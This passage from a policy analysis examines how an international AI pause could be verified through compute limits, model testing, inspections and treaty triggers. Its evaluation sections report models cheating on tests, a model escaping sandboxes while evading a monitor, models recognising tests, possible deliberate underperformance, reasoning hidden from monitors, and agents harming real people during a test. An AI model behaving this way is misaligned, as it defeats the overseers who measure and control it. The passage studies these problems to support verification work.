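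A team like this needs little compute. If 40 agents each write 100 tokens a second for 11 days, they produce about 3.8 billion tokens. With a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, that takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one-fortieth of the Monitored Threshold. A larger model would need more, and reading the files the agents work on would add to the total. But the draft's thresholds count only training compute, so the team wouldn't exceed them however large it was.

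Formal proof is unusually well suited to teams of agents. People can divide a proof into many small statements, and a program checks each one, so one agent's mistake doesn't spread to the others' work. It is harder to judge how much a team would add to research without automatic checks on intermediate results. The agents in the 2023 survey had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10 on short programming problems, but a computer can check those solutions too.

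The MIRI draft also restricts research, but its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Ways of organising agents seem to be excluded too, so a party to the agreement could openly improve them throughout the pause.

### Weights that are already public

The second hard case is a model whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them public. They accept that no agreement could stop people from using the public ones, because nobody can recall the copies. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available within a year. On that estimate, the best public models on the first day of a pause would be less than a year behind the best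 private ones.

Cursor has shown that a company can add substantial capability to a model that another company pretrained. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had made public. A statement from Moonshot, reproduced in Willison (2026), describes an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor trained the model further on a large body of code and then used reinforcement learning. The resulting model performed about as well on programming tests as the best models of March 2026.

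In May, Cursor improved the same public weights again with 25 times as many artificial training tasks, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the new version came third in one independent ranking of programming agents. By then, Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, which suggests that it too saw limits in the old base.

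Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of all the compute behind Composer 2.5. If that figure is right, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot had. Assuming Moonshot used at least 10²⁴ FLOP, Cursor used more than 5 × 10²⁴, over 50 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. The limit would therefore have ruled out this kind of project, but would probably have allowed one the size of DeepSeek-R1's.

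Running a public model is much easier than retraining it. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1,040 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a cluster that the MIRI draft exempts from inspection. At a tenth of their rated speed, those chips could in principle generate about 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 250 agents at 100 tokens a second each. The memory left for the agents' work would probably limit the number to well below 250, but a few dozen seems possible.

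### What a pause could limit

The MIRI draft caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP. For models that existed before the agreement, the cap covers any further training. The cap would hinder some ordinary work, because companies use large post-training runs to build specialised products and to make models safer. The coalition could make exceptions, for example for medical technology or safety evaluations.

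The cap would allow most of the improvements in the 2023 survey. Their extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, and 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run is 10²³ FLOP. The draft doesn't specify whether the operations that generate attempts during reinforcement learning count towards the cap. If a developer trains on one attempt in twenty, excluding those operations would allow nearly eight times as much computation. The draft also applies its thresholds to each run separately, so a developer could train the same model in ten runs of just under 10²² FLOP, almost 10²³ in total, without needing approval. To prevent this, the parties would have to count successive runs together.

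A further weakness is that developers could make up for less reinforcement learning by running the model longer on each task. If, as Ord's figures suggest, ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about as much as three times more running time, a developer could offset a hundredfold cut by running the model about ten times longer. That would be expensive for a company with millions of customers, but a government with a few important problems could afford it.

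The parties could instead forbid any change to the weights. Inspectors would record a hash of every approved model and check that monitored chips held no others. Scher and Thiergart also propose strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, so that inspectors would only have to watch that site. A freeze is simpler than a cap because inspectors wouldn't need to estimate FLOP. But if somebody found a way to make an approved model help with a biological weapon, its developer couldn't train the weakness away. The rule would also be hard on ordinary users, because companies couldn't adapt models to their own work and the models' knowledge would go out of date, although a search tool would help with that. Inspectors could approve individual updates, but they would then have to judge whether each one made the model more capable. A freeze also wouldn't limit gains from tools, longer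 running time or teams of agents, or cover copies outside the monitored sites.

That leaves limits on inference itself. The parties could restrict how long a model works on one task, how many copies one customer may run, or what customers may use it for. A limit on running time would hurt ordinary users directly. On the mathematics test in Ord's example, cutting running time a hundredfold would take o1's score from about 80% back to 20%. Customers can easily get round limits on each customer by opening several accounts, and a state that runs its own data centres doesn't need an account.

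Restricting uses would do less harm to most people, but a person or program would have to read customers' requests. AI companies already look for requests about biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough that monitoring is. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. They argue that a halt has to start before anyone has trained a model that could do serious harm through inference alone. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously good enough at AI research for this to be a pressing problem. That judgement looks dated after Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code in April 2026.

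Small diversions are hard to find because ordinary AI services run at such a large scale. At a tenth of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could run about 150,000 agents with a model like Kimi K2.5. An operator could assign 1% of them, or 1,500 agents, to forbidden research, and every chip would still hold an approved model. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify with enough confidence. Applying that rule to inference could shut down many of the services the agreement is meant to preserve, while the exempt clusters of sixteen chips kept running.

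## Whether a model's capability can be measured reliably

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, inspectors could test the model itself. Companies and government institutes already test many models before release, so a verification body could build on existing work. But tests are much better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Solving a hard problem without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators wrote a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped the attempt too early. The parties to a pause would want to know that nobody has a model above a certain level, so they would have to rely on tests that models failed.

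Chance alone can make failures misleading. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of its attempts. If evaluators let it try ten times, there is a 60% chance that they see nothing but failures (0.95¹⁰). A state that owned the model could let it try a hundred times and would almost certainly succeed at least once. When every attempt has failed, statisticians have a simple rule for the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

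highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of failed attempts

A model that fails a task 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 3%. At that rate, a state that made a thousand attempts could expect about 30 successes. More failed attempts would lower the rate that remains plausible, but repeating the test doesn't help if the prompt was bad or the model lacked a tool it needed.

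### Tests that wear out

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines. In early 2025 the best model scored 8% on it (Phan et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, now lists the exam as a "legacy" evaluation in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a revised version, HLE-Diamond.

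Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. A much stronger model would then score about the same, so a state could improve its models substantially without the results showing it. The parties could switch to a harder test, but 40% on the new test is not directly comparable with 74% on the old one, and they might have to argue about how to convert the scores every year or two.

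Leaked questions can also make test scores unreliable. If questions reach the internet, developers may train on them, knowingly or not, and the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. METR keeps its tasks private for this reason. A treaty would make secrecy harder, because a state that ran the test on its own computers could copy every question. Inspectors might have to assume they can use each question only once per country.

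Models can also pass by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as appearing to complete a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its surroundings. Evaluators therefore need to check even passing results. Under a pause, leaks and cheating would make models look stronger than they are, which is safer than the opposite error but could lead one side to accuse the other of a violation that never happened.

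A model's measured capability also depends heavily on whether evaluators measure its best performance or its consistent performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. It included only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when a success in any of four tries counted. When they had to be right every time, including on close variants of the same question, they averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

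The low figure should worry anyone who relies on a model at work, but a rival state should worry more about the high one, because the model's owner can run it many times and keep the best answer, as long as somebody can tell which answer is best. Many benchmarks report the score from a single try, which would therefore understate the capability that the parties to a pause want to measure.

### A scale in working hours

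METR's measure of task length, which it calls a model's time horizon, avoids a fixed top score by expressing difficulty in human working time. The model itself usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. There are more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
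2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The curve is, in essence:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ H)ᵝ)

L is the length of the task, H is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, that probability is one half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks.

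A model's time horizon is a single number that covers very uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a modest time horizon might be completely reliable at the kind of task that a rival state fears.

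*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached about a work week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

These figures are less exact than they look because few of the tasks are long. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, criticizes people for drawing large conclusions from just 14 tasks in the range that mattered at the time. Suppose a model completes seven of 14 tasks that each take people 16 hours. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 24% and 76%. With β at 1, the formula then gives a horizon between 5 and 50 hours. At the current pace, that range covers a year of progress, so two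 states could look at the same result and disagree by a year about how advanced the model was.

The fitted curve can also produce odd results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nearly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because its failures on every task of two to four hours pulled the curve down. METR (2026) describes a related flaw. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so if a model gets better at the hardest tasks, its calculated horizon at 80% success can fall. Inspectors who used the 80% horizon to enforce a treaty could record an improved model as weaker.

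When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the curve doesn't reach 50% within the tested range, so the time horizon becomes a guess about tasks outside that range. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated results and warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human completion times for them as estimates.

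Timing three professionals on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and METR needs many tasks. If the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, the same exercise will take 1,200 hours per task. A pause that really stopped progress would help, because the evaluators' tasks would go out of date more slowly.

Longer tasks wouldn't make METR's scale measure judgement, because most of its tasks have answers that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capability index. A state worried about AI that does AI research would need tests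 of judgement as well as programming. Tests of judgement depend on human graders, and graders from different states might not agree.

### What evaluators can bring out

The result also depends on how well the evaluators elicit the model's abilities. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a program to give it tools and instructions, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then starts about 1,000 runs, each with a limit on time and tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks, while a state that had built the model would have had months to find the best tools and settings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their own models with around 10,000 times more compute than members of the public do.

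Refusals can change a score just as much. AISI asked a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, to break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach) while a program monitored its actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says the model refused in 64% of its runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting refusals as failures would have lowered the 45% to about 16%, assuming the model refused equally often in every sandbox. The model's owner could probably train most refusals away, so a rival should pay attention to the 45%.

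Measurements from different organisations can differ by far more than that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success estimated from METR's scale with those OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. For the same models, the METR-based figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of the difference presumably comes from the tasks, since everyday research is messier than METR's tests, and the METR-based figures were extrapolations. But with a gap of around 40 times, a treaty party acting in bad faith could make a model look far more or less capable by choosing the scale that suited it.

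How reliably a capability can be measured also depends on the evaluators' access to the model. Evaluators who use a model only through an API, the interface that customers' programs use, can change the prompt and the tools, while those who have the weights can also fine-tune the model. A developer might have trained the model to do a certain task well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, which ordinary prompting would almost never find. Fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples may bring out the skill without the phrase, because the skill is still in the weights. If the model still fails after serious fine-tuning, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the skill than a failure under prompting alone, but it isn't proof, since a better set of examples might have worked.

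### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, among the same AISI tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it acted differently as a result. The test also examined the model's behavior rather than its capability, and a model that suspects it is being tested may simply try its best. If the model also raised this possibility in 96% of its real jobs, it would have no useful way to tell a test from ordinary work.

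To find out whether a model can tell tests from real use, evaluators have to compare the two. AISI has done some of this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models working as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no instance of it. AISI ran these tests with a modified version of Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic, and the changes substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. AISI also took summaries of tasks that its own staff had given a coding assistant and ran them through the simulation. If a model still suspects a test when the task is real, the cause must be something in the simulated surroundings.

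A model that recognised a capability test could deliberately underperform. Partly for that reason, METR had an AI read GPT-5's written reasoning before trusting the scores, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This check works less well if the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

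*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report on these tests, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning. But the trend leaves evaluators checking a pause with less and less evidence besides the score itself.

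### Testing the model that was declared

Today's evaluators usually work with a developer that wants its model to look good, or at least doesn't mind if it does. Under a pause, a state would want its models to look weak. It could give evaluators an older model instead of training a newer one to hide its abilities.

Inspectors can guard against a substitute with the same hashes they would use to check training logs:

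1. The developer registers a hash of each model's weights as soon as training or later tuning ends.
2. The inspectors compare the registered hash with the last entry in the training log.
3. They decide at short notice which registered model to test.
4. They load its weights on the test machine, calculate the hash themselves and compare.
5. They take a random sample of answers that the monitored data centre gave to real requests, and check that the test copy produces the same ones.

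The last step is to connect the model on the test machine to the one in service. Secure processors and cryptographic proofs like Anthropic's FlashProve could eventually help. Companies often store a model's parameters with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. This changes the model's hash, although the two versions behave almost identically, so inspectors would have to register every version.

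If all this works, it proves that a declared model is the one on the test machine, but it provides no information about undeclared models. A state could honestly submit ten models and keep an eleventh on a computer the inspectors don't know about. A model as large as Kimi K2.5 fits on a single portable drive, so searching for a hidden copy is even less promising than searching for hidden chips.

Undeclared models distort estimates of progress even when nobody is cheating. Mowshowitz points out that from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. Adding the company's internal models made that reading untenable. The estimated speed-up was about 1.7-fold before the latest internal model was added to the data and about 1.9-fold afterwards.

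### What evaluators learn from the inside

That estimate comes from METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which examined a frontier company in unusual depth for an outside group. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

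METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

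When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even people with broad internal access could not determine which explanation was right.

The wide interval is less of a problem for checking a pause, though, because inspectors would expect progress close to zero at a company that had stopped. An estimate too rough to distinguish 1.3 from 3 could still distinguish normal progress from none, at least after several months of data. It would probably miss slow gains by a small team.

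The larger obstacle is that Anthropic cut so much of the key evidence. It had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and said it was withholding confidential material that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

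This arrangement is sensible between companies, but under a treaty the report's readers would be the rivals Anthropic wants to keep information from. A Chinese ministry with only the public version would have to trust METR about the rest, and the US government would be in the same position with a report on a Chinese laboratory. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full text, which would help American legislators but not the Chinese government.

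Inside access corrected the public record. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have discovered either point by testing the released models.

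Tests are usually much more limited. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release using API access, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

| Access | What evaluators can do | Example | What can escape them |
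|---|---|---|---|
| API | Try prompts and tools | METR's time horizons for released models | Unreleased models, skills that prompting doesn't bring out |
| API and answers from the developer | Also ask about training and internal results | METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Whatever the developer leaves out |
| The weights | Fine-tune the model and check its identity | Any test of an open model | The developer's other models |
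| The company's offices and data | Follow progress over time and interview staff | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Work that happens elsewhere |

Some companies have begun to make inside access permanent. Amodei, who wanted embedded evaluators at every frontier company, committed Anthropic in September 2026 to hosting them and giving them ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

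Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that evaluators need persistent, deep access because some claims can't be checked on a finished model, such as the claim that training never rewarded it for undermining its developers. A pause would depend on a similar claim, that nobody had worked to make a model more capable, which evaluators could judge only by watching developers work.

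Evaluators inside a company could also look beyond test scores. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its compute, and what share of research spending goes on equipment instead of people. They consider no single measure reliable, so they would combine several and share the sensitive ones only with auditors or selected officials. If the scores of a paused company's models stayed flat while the company moved half its compute into unexplained experiments, evaluators would have good reason to ask about those experiments.

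The staffing would not be a serious burden. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. But an embedded team sees only the company that lets it in, so a state that wanted to cheat could move the forbidden work to a military laboratory and have the evaluators watch a company that complies.

### Where tests could still support a pause

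Tests look most promising for narrow, dangerous skills, such as breaking into a computer network. The task has a definite outcome, specialists know how to attempt it, and evaluators can concentrate their effort on it. AISI used cyber tests to place two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind comparable closed ones. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. To verify a pause with such tests, a rival state would have to let foreigners learn how well its models can attack them, and both sides would have to share dangerous test material. A pause limited to such skills would also be much narrower than a halt to all progress.

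The parties could allow for error by stopping well short of the level they fear. If evaluators think their best efforts might understate a model's time horizon by a factor of four, they could treat a model as too capable once its measured horizon reached a quarter of the dangerous one. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that margin equals about seven months of progress. Both states would have to give up models that may be harmless, and each would have to believe the other was doing the same. A margin doesn't help if evaluators never get to test a model.

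When a model fails a capability test, full access to its weights would do the most to strengthen the evidence that it lacks the capability, because evaluators could fine-tune the model and run it for as long as they liked. Giving that access is risky for the owner, since the weights of a frontier model are worth billions of dollars and anyone who copied them would have the model. An American company might give its weights to AISI under strict conditions, but it is hard to imagine it giving them to a Chinese institute, or a Chinese company giving its weights to an American one.

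A shared test site could make that easier. Both states would supply staff and inspect the equipment, and the model would run in a sealed room like the one proposed for checking samples of a data centre's work. But each state would have to bring its best models to a place it did not fully control, and accept a bad result it could not easily dispute.

The site would also need good security because a model under test could harm people outside it. During one of AISI's cyber tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, and AISI paused its riskiest tests when it reported the incident in August 2026. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says AISI resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. A similar accident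 at a joint site, with one country's model attacking people in the other, could damage an international pause more than a disappointing score would.

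## Compute triggers and capability triggers compared

A trigger is the measured condition, such as a FLOP count or test score above a set limit, at which a treaty obligation begins to apply. The choice of trigger determines which models a pause wrongly allows or wrongly stops. Suppose a laboratory uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, a skill the parties have forbidden. Suppose also that a weather service uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that can only forecast the weather. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the laboratory could proceed with approval, but the weather service could not proceed at all.

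### Four conditions a treaty could use

A compute trigger applies when training passes a set number of FLOP, and a capability trigger applies when a model shows a specified skill in tests. A rate trigger applies when models improve faster than an agreed pace. A use trigger applies when someone uses a model for a forbidden purpose, such as designing a pathogen.

| | Compute used | Capability shown | Rate of progress | Forbidden use |
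|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors observe it before the model exists? | Yes, from the plan and the running total | No, but they can test unfinished versions | No, they need at least two models to compare | No |
| Harmless work it stops | Large specialised models | Little, if the test is well chosen | Safe improvements that come quickly | Almost none |
| Danger it misses | Small models trained with better methods | Skills the tests don't bring out | A slow climb to a dangerous level | Anything done in secret |
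| Does it stay valid as methods improve? | No, it loosens | Yes, but the tests wear out | Only while the scale lasts | Yes |
| What a party must reveal | The size of its training runs | The model, perhaps with its weights | Internal results over months or years | Customers' requests |
| Who could settle a dispute | Auditors with the training logs | Evaluators, who may disagree | Statisticians, who may also disagree | Investigators, after the event |

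Only the compute trigger can stop a model before it exists. This is a large advantage for a pause, because a forbidden model's weights can be copied or stolen once it is trained. The use trigger, at the other extreme, hardly ever penalises harmless work, but it allows every step up to the harm.

A rate trigger depends on measuring change, which takes time. Suppose the parties agree that METR's time horizon may double no faster than every 7.2 months, half the recently reported pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute would meet this limit, because it also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

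After six months, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 71 hours at the permitted pace and 127 hours at the old one. These differ by a factor of 1.8, which is well within the error of a horizon estimated from a few long tasks. After a year they would differ by a factor of 3.2, and inspectors could perhaps tell them apart, but by then a violator would have made two years of permitted progress.

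### Triggers in laws and proposals

Legislators have so far mostly chosen compute triggers. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer estimates the total from its chip-hours or from the model's size and training data. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold.

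A developer may argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission may designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A dangerous model that was a year behind might not meet it. If a pause kept the most advanced models from improving, the standard would stop rising.

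California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total, which the developer calculates, includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

New York's RAISE Act also started with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 added a minimum training cost of $100 million, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That clause addressed the gap that distillation leaves in FLOP counts. Amendments then brought the law closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million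 will have to publish safety frameworks.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for legislation published in June, would cover developers whose models need "more than 10²⁵ training FLOP" and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case "it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities". Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, listed evaluation performance among the possible thresholds, so the company seems to have moved towards criteria that are easier to measure.

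A test based on revenue or spending works reasonably well inside one country, where companies file audited accounts, but it would be nearly useless between states. A military laboratory has no revenue, and its government can record the spending under another budget heading.

A developer whose model crosses any of these thresholds can continue the project but has to do things like test for serious risks, publish a safety framework or report incidents. If the law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer loses some time and money. Under a pause, the same mistake would cancel the model, so the parties can't assume that a threshold taken from one of these laws would be equally tolerable.

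The United States has also tried a classified threshold. A 2026 executive order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government secure access to powerful models that meet the threshold. The access could last up to 30 days before a broader release to trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Secrecy stops developers from tuning a model to score just below the threshold, but it also stops a foreign government from telling whether a given model has crossed it. Two states could exchange classified thresholds, though each would still have to show the other its test results.

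Capability thresholds are common in the companies' own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that most describe dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with them. The company usually runs the tests and interprets the results itself.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a capability trigger is hard to keep when rivals have none. Its earlier policy would have stopped training at a certain capability level unless the company could be certain the AI would be safe, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive explained in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry,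 and doesn't commit the company to following those recommendations unconditionally. A treaty could remove the worry about competitors, but it wouldn't make it easier to decide when a model had reached the specified capability level.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from September 2026 that has not become law, relies most heavily on capability. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition includes systems that can "easily" be modified to reach that level. Testing the finished model wouldn't be enough to apply this definition, because evaluators would also need the weights and time to try the modifications.

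The bill goes further by banning any system with one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. An evaluator could test for this by giving a model research tasks or by measuring how much faster a company progresses with its help. METR tried something like the second at Anthropic and estimated that progress was twice as fast, but couldn't rule out a factor of 1.3 or 3. The bill doesn't specify how much acceleration would qualify.

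Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use, since its sponsors have said that today's AI "can automate research to build smarter AI". The sponsors might reply that they want to stop the leading laboratories now, so a trigger that today's models meet works as intended. That reply is fair for the ban on development but weaker for the ban on possession, which would apply to anyone who had downloaded a capable enough public model. In a treaty, the same wording could put every major party in violation on the first day.

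### Two models, eight triggers

The models from the start of this section come out very differently under these rules.

| Trigger | Network-attack model, 8 × 10²³ FLOP | Weather model, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's compute limits | Legal with approval and monitoring | Illegal without an exception |
| EU AI Act | No presumption, but the Commission could designate it if it is general-purpose | Outside these rules, because it is not general-purpose |
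| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Too small | Too small, and not general-purpose |
| Anthropic's framework | Too small, unless legislators add a capability threshold | Too small |
| US executive order | Depends on the classified threshold | Depends on the classified threshold, but unlikely to count |
| Precursor traits | Illegal if the skill is on the list | Legal, unless the bill's separate pause on "advanced" AI includes it |
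| Rate limit | Counts only if it beats earlier models by too much, too soon | No effect |
| Ban on dangerous uses | Legal until somebody attacks a network | Legal |

The existing compute laws would not cover the attack model because their thresholds are 12 to 125 times its training compute. Only the precursor traits would clearly cover it, and only after somebody had tested it for the right skill. A laboratory with 10,000 H100s could train it in 2.3 days, so a rule triggered by complaints would be far too slow.

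Any exception to a compute limit, even one for the weather model, would need its own check, because a state could call a language model a weather model. Inspectors could use the training log to confirm that the data were temperatures, pressures and winds, and re-run a few segments of the training to confirm that the model had learned from them. That would take some work, but the weather service has less to hide than an AI company does. Models trained on a mixture of text and scientific data would be harder to classify.

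### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit a quantity that neither could measure directly on the other's territory. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above the equivalent of 150 kilotons of TNT. Each side estimated the other's yields from the seismic waves that reached its instruments:

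magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield)

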